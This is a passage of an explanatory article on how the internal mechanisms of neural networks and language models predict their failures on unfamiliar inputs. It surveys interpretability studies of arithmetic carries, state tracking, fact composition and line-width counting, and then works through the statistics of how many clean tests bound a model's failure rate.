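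They used five tasks: deciding whether a price lies in a given range, working out which of two people a sentence refers to, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction. They changed each task in two ways that don't affect how to solve it. In the price task, for example, typos lowered accuracy from 96% to 80%, and replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered it to 91%.

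Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm already found in the model. In the price task, the model checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and answers yes if both are true. Huang and colleagues first swap activity between runs on familiar questions to find the part of the model's activity that carries each of these intermediate results.

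The researchers then test a new question by copying its intermediate results into the model's runs on old questions. Suppose the model correctly answers no when asked whether a $3 item costs between $5 and $9. The price is below the upper limit but not above the lower one. The new question is whether a 6 lira item costs between 4 and 8 lira. The researchers copy the activity for "above the lower limit" from the new run into the old one. If the model worked out this result properly for the new question, its answer to the old question should change to yes. They repeat this with many old questions and score the new answer by the average success of the transplants. A low score suggests that the model didn't use its usual method on the new question, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

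The other method, value probing, takes less computation. It trains a probe to read the intermediate result from the same part of the activity, and uses the probe's certainty as the score. The certainty should be low if the activity for a new question lies between the patterns for "true" and "false", or far from both.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that need no knowledge of the mechanism. One is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own words. The other is a probe that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activity at the last token of the prompt. These are some of the AUC-ROC figures on the changed tasks, with the better of several versions for confidence and for simulation:

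| Task and change | Confidence | Right-or-wrong probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Two people, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Instruction, longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Instruction, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

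Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was often no better than the methods that don't use the mechanism.

The right-or-wrong probe shows the danger of trusting results on familiar inputs. In the price task, it scored 0.96 with dollars, better than counterfactual simulation at 0.91. With a different currency symbol, the probe's score fell to 0.63, while simulation's fell only to 0.86. The probe had evidently learned to detect something that accompanies wrong answers about dollars but not wrong answers in general.

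A method with an AUC-ROC of 0.86 is still far from a reliable alarm. It might catch 78% of the wrong answers if it also flags 22% of the right ones. With the new currency, the model gets about 90 of every 1,000 questions wrong. The alarm would catch 70 of them but also flag 200 correct answers, so about three in four warnings would be false. Huang and colleagues tested equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which doesn't affect the AUC-ROC but hides this high share of false warnings.

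The method also works only when the algorithm is known, which is true of few capabilities. For exam questions, the researchers could use only the multiple-choice format that all the questions share, and the method predicted failures only slightly better than the model's confidence did. They looked for intermediate results with linear mappings, which can miss results that the model stores in another form. They also chose changes that were known to lower the model's accuracy, so it is untested whether the method would give useful warnings about a change that nobody anticipated.

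### Does the model use the same parts throughout?

A model that runs one algorithm across a whole domain should use roughly the same parts for every input. If it uses different parts for different inputs, it may have several narrower mechanisms that leave some inputs uncovered. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) turns this idea into a measurement that doesn't require knowing the algorithm.

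Sun divides a task into groups of problems. For each group, the method estimates how much ablating each connection in the model changes performance, and ranks the connections by importance. It then compares the rankings for each pair of groups using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. A model has a stable circuit if the average correlation is above a chosen threshold for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

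Sun sorted addition problems for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. At a threshold of 0.6, the groups fell into roughly five families, and sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number. A general procedure should treat 4,321 + 56 and 56 + 4,321 alike because they have the same answer, but the model was usually more accurate when the longer number came first. Reversing the numbers sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20%.

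Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer, but it sometimes dropped steeply between families. The number of families, however, depends on the threshold the researcher sets. At a lower threshold of 0.4, all 64 groups belonged to one family, so the model didn't have five unrelated methods.

A second test used logical expressions and an even smaller model, phi-1.5. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, adding brackets never changes its meaning. But phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits for expressions with and without brackets, and adding brackets lowered its accuracy by 40%. The circuits also differed when the expressions contained "and", but accuracy held up much better. Sun had expected this, because brackets can change the order in which "not" and "and" apply. Different circuits are therefore a warning sign only when the right method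 would treat the inputs alike, and the researcher has to know which inputs those are.

These results show that changes in the circuit correlate with changes in accuracy, but they don't show that the circuit can forecast accuracy, because Sun measured both on the same groups of problems. Ranking the connections also required the right answers, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly. Different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms, either. Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits for copying tokens that shared one core. Sun acknowledges that two circuits could carry out the same procedure, but argues that a model with fewer duplicate circuits should still generalise better.

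### From numerals to words

A more recent study, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, September 2026), does make predictions about individual problems without using the answers. The researchers gave 13 models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in numerals and in words. The models came from six families and had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights. A problem such as "44 + 22 =" became "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" in English, with similar versions in Spanish and Italian.

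| Format | Median accuracy | Share of parts in common with the numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 6.9% |

To find the circuit for each format, the researchers compared every problem with a version that swaps plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 with 44 − 22. They estimated how much each unit in the MLP layers contributes to the model's preference for its answer to the original problem over its answer to the swapped one. The circuit is the 1% of units that contribute most. The procedure uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, so it works even where the model usually fails.

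The last column of the table shows the share of the two circuits' combined units that belong to both. Two random sets of this size would have about 0.5% in common, so even the Italian circuits overlap with the numeral circuits far more than expected by chance. Models with more overlap were more accurate on English words (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish words (0.58). For Italian, the correlation was not statistically significant.

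For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the estimated contributions of the numeral circuit's units and called the total its loading. In English, the problems a model solved had significantly higher loadings than those it failed in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was low and rose with higher loadings, though models still often failed even then. The numeral circuit therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for solving problems written in words. A model could use it and still go wrong earlier, for instance by misreading "quarantaquattro".

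This asymmetry is useful for someone who wants warnings, but it's less impressive where models usually fail. For a typical model, predicting failure on every Italian problem would be right 93% of the time, without looking inside the model. English is a better test because the models solved a substantial share of those problems.

Because the estimates come from a shortcut, the researchers also patched the numeral circuit directly in all 13 models. They ran each model on problems with the signs exchanged, set the circuit's units to their activity on the original problem, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the preference moved further on problems the model had solved than on problems it had not. The effect of patching random units was much more weakly related to accuracy.

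The circuit has to come from problems that the model can solve. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found from numeral problems that the model got wrong predicted almost nothing about its success on problems written in words. That circuit came from 400 problems, while the one that did predict success came from 1,600, so part of the difference could be noise. The problems used to find the circuit don't have to be in numerals, though. When de Varda and colleagues chose samples with 80% correct answers in each format, the circuit from any format predicted success in all the others.

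The main alternative to this method is entropy, a much simpler measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Anyone can calculate it from the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuit loading and entropy each explained about the same share of the variation in correctness in English, an estimated 11.0% and 11.9%. Entropy was clearly better in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). Circuit loading still added some information that entropy lacked, and it matched or beat probes trained on 2,000 labelled numeral problems.

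So most of the variation in correctness remained unexplained even in the best case. De Varda and colleagues also say they don't know what computation the shared units perform. The overlap would look the same whether two formats shared a general algorithm or a large set of heuristics.

### Does a predictive sign have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answer can reliably indicate how it will behave. Li and colleagues disagree, arguing that a good prediction is valuable whether or not the model uses the feature behind it. They point to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance through correlations.

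The two teams are partly answering different questions. Li and colleagues compare many networks to find which rule each one learned. A head can be a good sign of the nesting rule even if it is a useless by-product, because the same training tends to produce both. Huang and colleagues compare many inputs given to a single model, where a by-product of the usual computation can easily stop correlating with the answer when the input changes, as the right-or-wrong probe did when the currency changed.

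Internal features that affect the model's answer have a better record of predicting errors in the second setting, but some still predict them poorly. Huang and colleagues found such features in early layers, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Measures that only summarise the output, such as confidence and entropy, can also predict errors well. Confidence beat counterfactual simulation on the longer instruction prompts, and entropy beat circuit loading on Spanish and Italian words.

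For someone who only wants a warning, the sign's record on new kinds of input therefore matters more than whether it is a cause. Knowing the cause gives a reason to expect the sign to keep working under a change that nobody has tested yet. It is also necessary for repairs. Someone who mistook the switching heads for the source of the nesting rule and strengthened them would probably have made the networks worse. But the evidence for a cause should also come from new inputs, because the effects of ablation on familiar strings were only weakly related to its effects on new ones.

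Prediction can also help researchers choose between explanations when several pass the same intervention tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that if two candidate locations for an intermediate result do equally well in swaps, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts the model's errors.

### A competition on olympiad problems

All these tests used small networks or fairly old language models on simple tasks. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* as a 2026 competition. The challenge extends the question to models that solve olympiad mathematics. AIMO stands for AI Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for AI systems.

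An entry to the challenge receives a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. It must predict whether the model will fail on most versions with that change. The organisers planned to use 180 problems, half of them never published, and at least eight models. For each problem, mathematicians write a template with the solution steps, from which the organisers generate the changed versions. The organisers leave out cases where the model doesn't solve the original consistently or where the changes have no clear effect.

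Changes that shouldn't matter can mislead strong models. The organisers give these examples, each for a single problem:

| Model | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Reworded | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typos | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | Irrelevant information | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Edits by an expert that keep the answer the same | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Made unsolvable | 100% | 10% |

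These are selected cases, so they don't show how often such drops occur. Every figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per version. With so few attempts, a fall from six right answers to three could be chance. The last row also measures something different, since a model can have a sound method for a problem and still fail to notice that a changed version has no solution. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro since the organisers ran these tests.

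The organisers tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the model's internal activity got 58% right, give or take 7.5 points, so it may be hardly better than guessing. A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence got 69% right, give or take 10 points.

The comparison is unequal, so it doesn't show that internal activity is uninformative. The probe reads the activity at the last token of the problem, before the model has written any reasoning. The confidence signals come from the reasoning itself, where a model of this type does most of its problem-solving. A better test would apply the probe throughout the reasoning, or look for the intermediate results that a solution needs according to the template, as Huang and colleagues did for prices.

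The workshop is on 11 December 2026, according to the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website. The organisers had planned to publish the final ranking on 1 December, but no results had appeared by early December. Entries may use weights, internal activity, token probabilities or any other statistics of the model's behaviour, so a high score won't by itself show that a method has identified how the model reasons. Ranked teams have to describe their methods, which should make it possible to see how much internal activity adds to confidence signals calculated without it.

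## How each kind has failed outside its training distribution

The competition is only about whether a model will fail on a changed problem. How it fails also matters, because errors that follow a rule are easier to plan for. To connect errors with mechanisms, we need cases where researchers identified the mechanism and measured accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. That leaves out some famous failures, such as the Go programs' trouble with rings, because nobody has established what causes them.

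### One digit of lookahead

Like the small addition networks, a language model has to choose the leading digit of a sum before it writes the digits to the right, whose columns might produce a carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models predict this carry by looking only one column ahead. Two of the models they studied, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, read and write numbers one digit at a time.

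For 147 + 293, such a model adds the hundreds digits, 1 and 2, and then uses the tens digits to determine whether to add a carry. Since 4 + 9 = 13, the tens carry whatever the units are, so the hundreds digit is 4. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to exactly 9, so the answer starts with 4 if the units carry and 3 if they don't. A model that uses only the tens to predict the carry can't determine which. The units do carry here, so the correct answer is 402.

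Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in the tens column, 10 add up to 9. One column of lookahead is enough for the other 90. A model that guesses at random when the digits add up to 9 would get the hundreds digit right 95% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4%, but they gave equal weight to each total from 0 to 18, and 9 is the most common total.

Adding more numbers makes larger carries possible. With four numbers, the units can send a carry of up to 3, so the carry out of the tens is unclear whenever their total ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for example, the tens add up to 28, and the hundreds could receive 2 or 3. In general, when k numbers are added (for k up to 10), the largest carry is k − 1. The last digit of a column's total is equally likely to be any digit, so the carry is unclear in (k − 1)/10 of all sums. The table compares the resulting predictions with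 the measured accuracy on the hundreds digit, for three-digit numbers and prompts without a worked example:

| Numbers added | Sums with an unclear carry | Predicted accuracy | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 30% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 6 | 50% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 8 | 70% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.8% |

The prediction is fairly close for sums of up to four numbers and much too high for sums of eight. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models saw few sums that long in training, but did not check.

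Sorting two-number sums by type of carry gives stronger evidence. When the tens digits alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds, Mistral and Gemma both got the hundreds digit right at least 99% of the time. When the tens digits added up to 9, so that the carry depended on the units, Mistral got the hundreds digit right 77% of the time with a carry from the units and 71% without one. Gemma got 81% and 86%, respectively.

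In a newer version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues also intervened on a later model, Gemma-2-9B. They ran it on sums without a carry, such as 347 + 231, and replaced the activity of its neurons for the tens digit with their activity on sums like 347 + 482, where the tens digits produce a carry. The probability of the original hundreds digit fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by about as much. So the model does use the tens column to determine whether to carry.

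### How much the lookahead explains

The same results show that the models don't follow the rule strictly. A model with no information about the units couldn't tell the two kinds of unclear sum apart, so its accuracies on the two kinds would add up to about 100% however it guessed. The total is 148% for Mistral and 167% for Gemma-7B, so some information about the units must influence the prediction of the hundreds digit, though not enough to make it reliable.

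Lookahead also can't explain most of the drop in whole-answer accuracy. When the models added four numbers instead of two, the share of completely correct answers fell from 93.4% to 41.7% for Mistral and from 96.5% to 37.6% for Gemma. The last digit never depends on a carry, yet Mistral's accuracy on it fell from 95.4% to 64.0%. Some of those errors could follow from a mistake in an earlier digit. For instance, a model that wrongly starts the answer to 256 + 142 with a 4 tends to continue with 400. But with four numbers, Mistral got the last digit wrong more often than the hundreds digit, so earlier mistakes can't explain all of the last-digit errors.

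Baeumel and colleagues treat their prediction as an upper limit, but it is one only if the model guesses at random. With four numbers, a tens total ending in 7 produces an extra carry only if the carry from the units is 3, which happens about 2% of the time. A model that always made the likelier guess would get about 95% of the hundreds digits right, not 85%. The models therefore fall short of 95% partly because they guess poorly.

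Llama-3-8B, which writes a three-digit answer as one token, got at least 99% right on every type of carry. Its weakness with carries appeared when an answer took two tokens, and the much larger Llama-3-70B had the same weakness. On six-digit sums, Llama-3-70B got the last digit of the first token right 79% of the time when there were no carries, 67% when the next column produced one, and 48% when the carry came from two columns away.

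Baeumel and colleagues call the rule a heuristic because it uses only part of the relevant input. But the model seems to apply it the same way to every sum, so its errors resemble those of column addition without carrying. A one-sentence description of the rule is enough to predict where the errors will occur, though not which way each guess will go.

### Shortcuts for tracking a state

Many tasks require a model to track a state, such as which cup hides a ball as someone moves the cups around. The obvious method is to update the state after every change, but a transformer has too few layers to do this in a single pass on long inputs, as with Othello-GPT's board.

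Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how transformers get round this. They called a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the length of the input. They proved that, for any system with a finite number of states, a transformer can use a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the length. Some systems need even fewer layers. For example, if a light switch flips at every 1 and stays put at every 0, a transformer can find its final position by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd, without following each step.

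Transformers learned shortcuts easily and did well on strings like those in training, but they became unreliable when the string length or the share of 1s changed. One likely reason is that a network can learn which counts of 1s are odd without learning what makes a count odd. In a random string of 40 symbols, half of them 1s on average, the count is nearly always between 14 and 26, so a network trained on such strings rarely sees a count of 36. Liu and colleagues avoided much of the problem by training the transformer to write down the state after each step, which led it to a step-by-step solution.

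A shortcut can be a short, exact procedure rather than a heuristic, such as counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd. The network probably failed because its version of this procedure covered only the totals in its training data.

### Two mechanisms for one task

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) provide one of the few direct comparisons between mechanisms. They trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through a sequence of 100 shuffles, giving the order after each one. Most of the detailed results come from Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights.

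Some of the models learned an associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles combined, so seven layers are enough for 128 shuffles.

Other models learned a mechanism that starts with parity. Every shuffle amounts to either an even or an odd number of swaps. A model can count the odd shuffles to tell whether the whole sequence is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. Parity works as a heuristic because it narrows the options, leaving three of the six orders when there are three objects. The model then chooses among the remaining orders with a procedure similar to the associative one.

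Li, Guo and Andreas distinguished the two types by looking inside the models. In the parity-first models, probes could recover the parity from early layers, and some early attention heads attended mostly to odd shuffles. The associative models had no such heads. Patching activity from another sequence into the middle layers of the parity-first models made them give an order with the wrong parity. Li, Guo and Andreas acknowledge that these signs are necessary for the two mechanisms but don't prove that a model uses exactly the procedure described. Sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed which type of model resulted.

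Both types of model were perfectly accurate up to about the length they had trained on, then their accuracy dropped steeply. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In the parity-first models, the parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the order did, so at some lengths a wrong answer still had the correct parity. In the associative models, parity and order failed together.

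Five GPT-2 models trained on short sequences first, and all five were perfect at 25 shuffles. When the length increased to 50, the two associative models could already handle it, but the three parity-first models could not.

Li, Guo and Andreas sorted many of their later models by how accuracy changed with length, because the full internal analysis took longer. If they sorted these five the same way, the types and the outcome are not fully independent. The comparison is more convincing for the models they examined with patching and probes.

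The failure must come from how the network implements the associative algorithm, not from the algorithm itself. Pythia-160M has twelve layers, enough for the algorithm to handle thousands of shuffles, and going from 100 to 200 takes only one more doubling. Training never required that extra doubling or covered later positions in the text.

### Newer results on longer sequences

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests a reason for such abrupt drops. It presents evidence that transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each sequence length, while recurrent networks, which update a stored state after every symbol, share one solution across lengths. A network with a separate solution for each length would have no solution for a length missing from its training data.

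Other papers from late 2026 compare architectures without identifying the mechanisms inside the networks, so they are weaker evidence on this question. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) tested networks on shuffles of five objects. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, got 99.9% of sequences right at length 40 and 85.8% at length 1,000. No transformer got any sequence right at length 100 or more. But the ordinary transformers had already failed at least 85% of sequences at length 40, a length within their training range, so they had never properly learned the task.

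The LSTM's accuracy declines gradually, but faster than it would if each step had the same small, independent chance of error. In that case, 99.9% accuracy at length 40 would become about 97.5% at length 1,000. Small inaccuracies in the stored state may accumulate until one of them changes the answer.

Adding recurrence to a transformer, so that it runs the same step repeatedly, also helps it handle sequences longer than those it trained on. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, report 97% accuracy on shuffles at eight times the training length, compared with less than 1% for a standard transformer. When their network passed its state on only once every four tokens, its accuracy at length 64 fell from 100% to 20%, but it still scored 99% on the light-switch task, where counting is enough. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) also finds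 large gains from recurrence, but accuracy still approaches chance on much longer sequences.

### Facts stored in the wrong layer

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of reasoning in small, eight-layer transformers. In the composition task, the network has to chain two facts. If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. In the comparison task, it has to look up a property of two people, such as their ages, and decide which is greater. The network answers without writing out the facts.

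The facts were artificial, and the composition task had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data included every fact, but Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the facts out of all the chained examples. They could then test the network on two kinds of new question: unseen chains of facts that had appeared in other chains during training, and chains of facts that had appeared only in isolation.

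When the network had just memorised its training examples, it got at most 9.2% of the unseen chains of practised facts right. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. It got none of the chains made from the isolated facts right, even after two million training steps. In the comparison task, where Wang and colleagues held facts back in the same way, the network did learn to compare facts it had seen only in isolation.

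The difference comes from the circuits. To chain two facts, the network looks up Barack's wife in its lower layers and Michelle's year of birth in its upper layers. It therefore needs a second copy of the birth fact in the upper layers, which training creates only for facts that appear as the second link in some training example. To compare two people's ages, the network looks up both in parallel in the lower layers and uses the upper layers only to compare the results, so one copy of each fact is enough.

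Wang and colleagues found that in the failed chains, the activity halfway through the network still correctly represented the person in the middle of the chain and the second question to ask about them, so the first lookup had worked. They also found that a transformer that reuses the same weights in different layers did better on isolated facts, as we would expect if the missing copy was the problem. If this explanation is right, an isolated fact should also work as the first link when the second link is a practised one. They didn't test this, because both facts in their test chains came from the isolated group.

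The composition network runs a general procedure on an incomplete store of facts. It has learned to chain facts, since it handles new chains of practised facts almost perfectly. But this doesn't make such a model reliable when someone adds new facts, because every chain that needs a missing copy will fail.

A later paper, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), studied a transformer that reuses its weights and found that even a network with a generalising circuit may not apply its ability to new facts as expected. It also found that long training and the formation of such a circuit don't always occur together. So someone who wants to know whether a model has the circuit should look for it directly rather than infer it from the late jump in accuracy.

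### An input that fools a counter

Claude 3.5 Haiku can keep to a fixed line width when it continues a text. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how long each line is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how it does this. Early attention heads estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Other heads compare this count with the width of the earlier lines to estimate the remaining room. Later layers compare that room with the length of the next word and start a new line if the word won't fit. The model adapted to every width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters, so this method is a good candidate for an algorithm.

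In the main example, lines are 50 characters wide and the current line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop. The model correctly predicts a line break, with a probability of 0.79.

To find an input that would disrupt the count, Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the counting heads do in other texts. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attended to the string "@@" instead. This string appears in git diffs, which record changes to code, and the model may have to count a line's length there from the "@@". When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

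They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those looked like pieces of code or separators. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to be more disruptive. Inserting strings also affected the model's answers to direct questions about which of two lines was longer.

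A network can run a sound procedure from the wrong starting point, so this failure would have been hard to predict from a summary of the algorithm alone. "Count the characters since the last line break" gives no reason to expect trouble from "@@". The researchers had to know which heads find the line break and what else those heads do.

### When a sound method is imprecise

The count is approximate. Each early head multiplies a rough number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Combining several heads improves the estimate, but probes that read the count after the first layers were still typically off by about five characters. Features for higher counts also respond to wider ranges, so the count gets less precise as the line gets longer.

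Some of that error may come from the probes, and later layers could compensate for it. But if the count is off by a few characters, mistakes should be most common when the next word barely fits or is slightly too long. GPT-J is a starker example of poor execution. It seems to add with something like the Clock but gets only 80.5% of small sums right.

### Comparing the error profiles

The table brings together the cases in which researchers have both described the mechanism and tested it on unfamiliar inputs:

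| Study | Mechanism | Unfamiliar inputs | Result | Pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baeumel and colleagues | Estimates the carry from one column | Sums of four numbers | Mistral's hundreds digit falls from 94.6% to 79.2% | Gradual on average, with errors where one column leaves the carry unclear |
| Li, Guo and Andreas | Parity, then pairwise combination | Longer sequences | Steep drop near the training length | Abrupt; parity stays right for longer than the order |
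| Li, Guo and Andreas | Pairwise combination alone | Longer sequences | Steep drop, generally later | Abrupt; parity and order fail together |
| Wang and colleagues | Looks up two facts in different layers | Chains of isolated facts | 0% | Total; the circuit shows which facts are missing |
| Wang and colleagues | Looks up two facts in the same layers | Comparisons of isolated facts | Ability carries over | No systematic failure found |
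| Gurnee and colleagues | Compares a character count with the line width | Stray code symbols in prose | A few strings disrupt the line break | Tied to particular strings; partly predictable from the heads' other roles |

The lookahead rule makes systematic errors, and the composition circuit, which is closer to an algorithm, fails completely on one class of inputs. These cases don't fit well with the common expectation that heuristics produce scattered errors that increase gradually, while algorithms work perfectly up to some limit.

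Whether a network fails gradually or abruptly seems to depend mostly on what the new inputs require. If they all need something the network lacks, such as a second copy of a fact, it fails on all of them at once. If only some of them go beyond what the mechanism can handle, average accuracy declines as their share grows. The addition results look gradual for this reason, but averaging over random sums can hide a sharp boundary between sums where the mechanism can determine the carry and sums where it can't.

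The table also over-represents failures that follow a clear pattern, because it includes only mechanisms simple enough for researchers to describe. A patchwork of thousands of overlapping rules is unlikely to appear in it. The closest example is Llama3-8B's heuristics for arithmetic, and the model's errors are hard to predict from them. Scattered errors may be common in large models even if they are almost absent from the cases researchers have explained.

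Even a good description of a model's mechanism may not explain its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) points out that a circuit can correctly answer a question that the full model gets wrong. Such a circuit may explain how the model does the task, but the cause of the error lies in the parts of the model that the researchers left out. The chess network that finds a winning move and then discards it is a similar case. Before using a mechanism to predict failures, researchers should check that it reproduces the model's known mistakes.

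The comparisons between shuffling models and between fact-lookup circuits are the strongest evidence, because the networks had similar training and the researchers could link a difference inside them to a difference in generalisation. The networks that classify brackets provide a third comparison, in which a first-bracket heuristic showed up only on new strings. But all of these networks are tiny by current standards. The larger models in the table, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, have no counterpart that scores the same on familiar inputs but uses a different mechanism.

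None of the pairs compares a compact algorithm with a large patchwork on the same task. Li, Guo and Andreas compared an associative algorithm with a similar one that starts from a parity heuristic, and Wang and colleagues compared two different tasks. In a fairer test, researchers would take several larger models with equal scores, identify their mechanisms using only familiar inputs, and write down the errors they expect before running the models on new inputs.

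## How many tests each kind of mechanism calls for

Most people who deploy a model don't know its mechanism, so they run it on many inputs and count the failures. If there are none, they can use the number of tests to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. How well that bound holds for other kinds of input depends on the mechanism.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose that a model fails on a share p of inputs and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same mix. All n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every p for which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate left is

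p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

(The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded.) So 3,000 passes without a failure put the failure rate below 0.1%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to AI safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. A model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

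The tests have to be independent. The 5,000 problems in GSM-Symbolic, for example, come from only 100 templates. If a model solves either every version of a template or none, 5,000 passes count as only 100 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.06%.

The bound also holds only for the mix of inputs the tester drew from. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a system that turns plain descriptions into formal engineering models succeeded in all 604 test cases. The paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, but only for cases drawn from the same mix.

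### When the mix changes

A heuristic ensemble's failure rate can vary across the domain. Suppose the ensemble splits the inputs into 200 regions, each with its own constant failure rate. A tester runs 3,000 random tests and all of them pass, but only three of them come from one rare region. With n = 3, the formula gives an upper bound of 63% on that region's failure rate.

This hardly matters when one input in 1,000 comes from that region. But if 20% of inputs in deployment do, the region alone could cause failures on 0.2 × 63% = 12.6% of all inputs.

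A tester who knows the deployment mix can bound the overall failure rate by testing 3,000 inputs drawn from it. If the mix is unknown, or an opponent can choose the inputs, as KataGo's attackers did, every region needs its own bound. Bounding one region's failure rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 tests without a failure, so 200 regions take about 600,000.

That is enough for a tester who will reject the model after any failure. If at least one region has a failure rate of 0.1% or more, the chance that all 200 regions pass every test is at most 5%. A tester needs more tests to report a bound for each region whatever the results and be 95% confident that all 200 bounds are correct. Each bound can then have only a 0.025% chance of being wrong, which takes about 8,290 tests per region, or 1.66 million in total.

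Drug researchers face the same problem when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they can apply the 3/n rule to subgroups, such as one age group, as well as to the whole sample. The bound is weaker for a small subgroup than for the whole sample.

### What a single mechanism saves

If one mechanism fails at the same rate on every input, the results of the first 3,000 tests apply to any mix of inputs. We can run fewer tests because we assume that the model handles the inputs within a region alike, and the uniform mechanism has one region while the ensemble has 200.

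| Claim | What the tester assumes | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% on the tested mix | Nothing about regions | 2,995 |
| Below 0.1% on any mix | The same failure rate everywhere | 2,995 |
| Below 0.1% on any mix | A constant failure rate within each of 200 regions | 599,000 |
| No failures on any mix | Each of 200 regions passes or fails as a whole | 200 |

The last row relies on the strongest assumption. The voting machine for two-digit sums shows how many tests that assumption can save. If one of the machine's band rules is missing and all 25 sums that depend on it come out wrong, a tester would need about 1,200 random sums for a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them. A tester who knew the bands could be certain of finding the gap by trying one sum from each of the 400 pairs of bands.

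An algorithm's failure rate can vary with the mix of problems. Column addition without carrying, for example, would fail more often when more of the problems require carrying.

Knowing the procedure can still help, because it may show how the failure rate should change beyond the tested inputs. Suppose a model adds column by column, with the same small, independent chance of a slip in each column. Then 3,000 correct sums of 20 digits contain 60,000 correct columns, which puts the slip rate below 0.005% per column. The failure rate for 100-digit sums should then be below 0.5%, even though the tester never ran one. For a heuristic ensemble, the same 3,000 tests would give no bound for 100-digit sums.

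### Partitions in software testing

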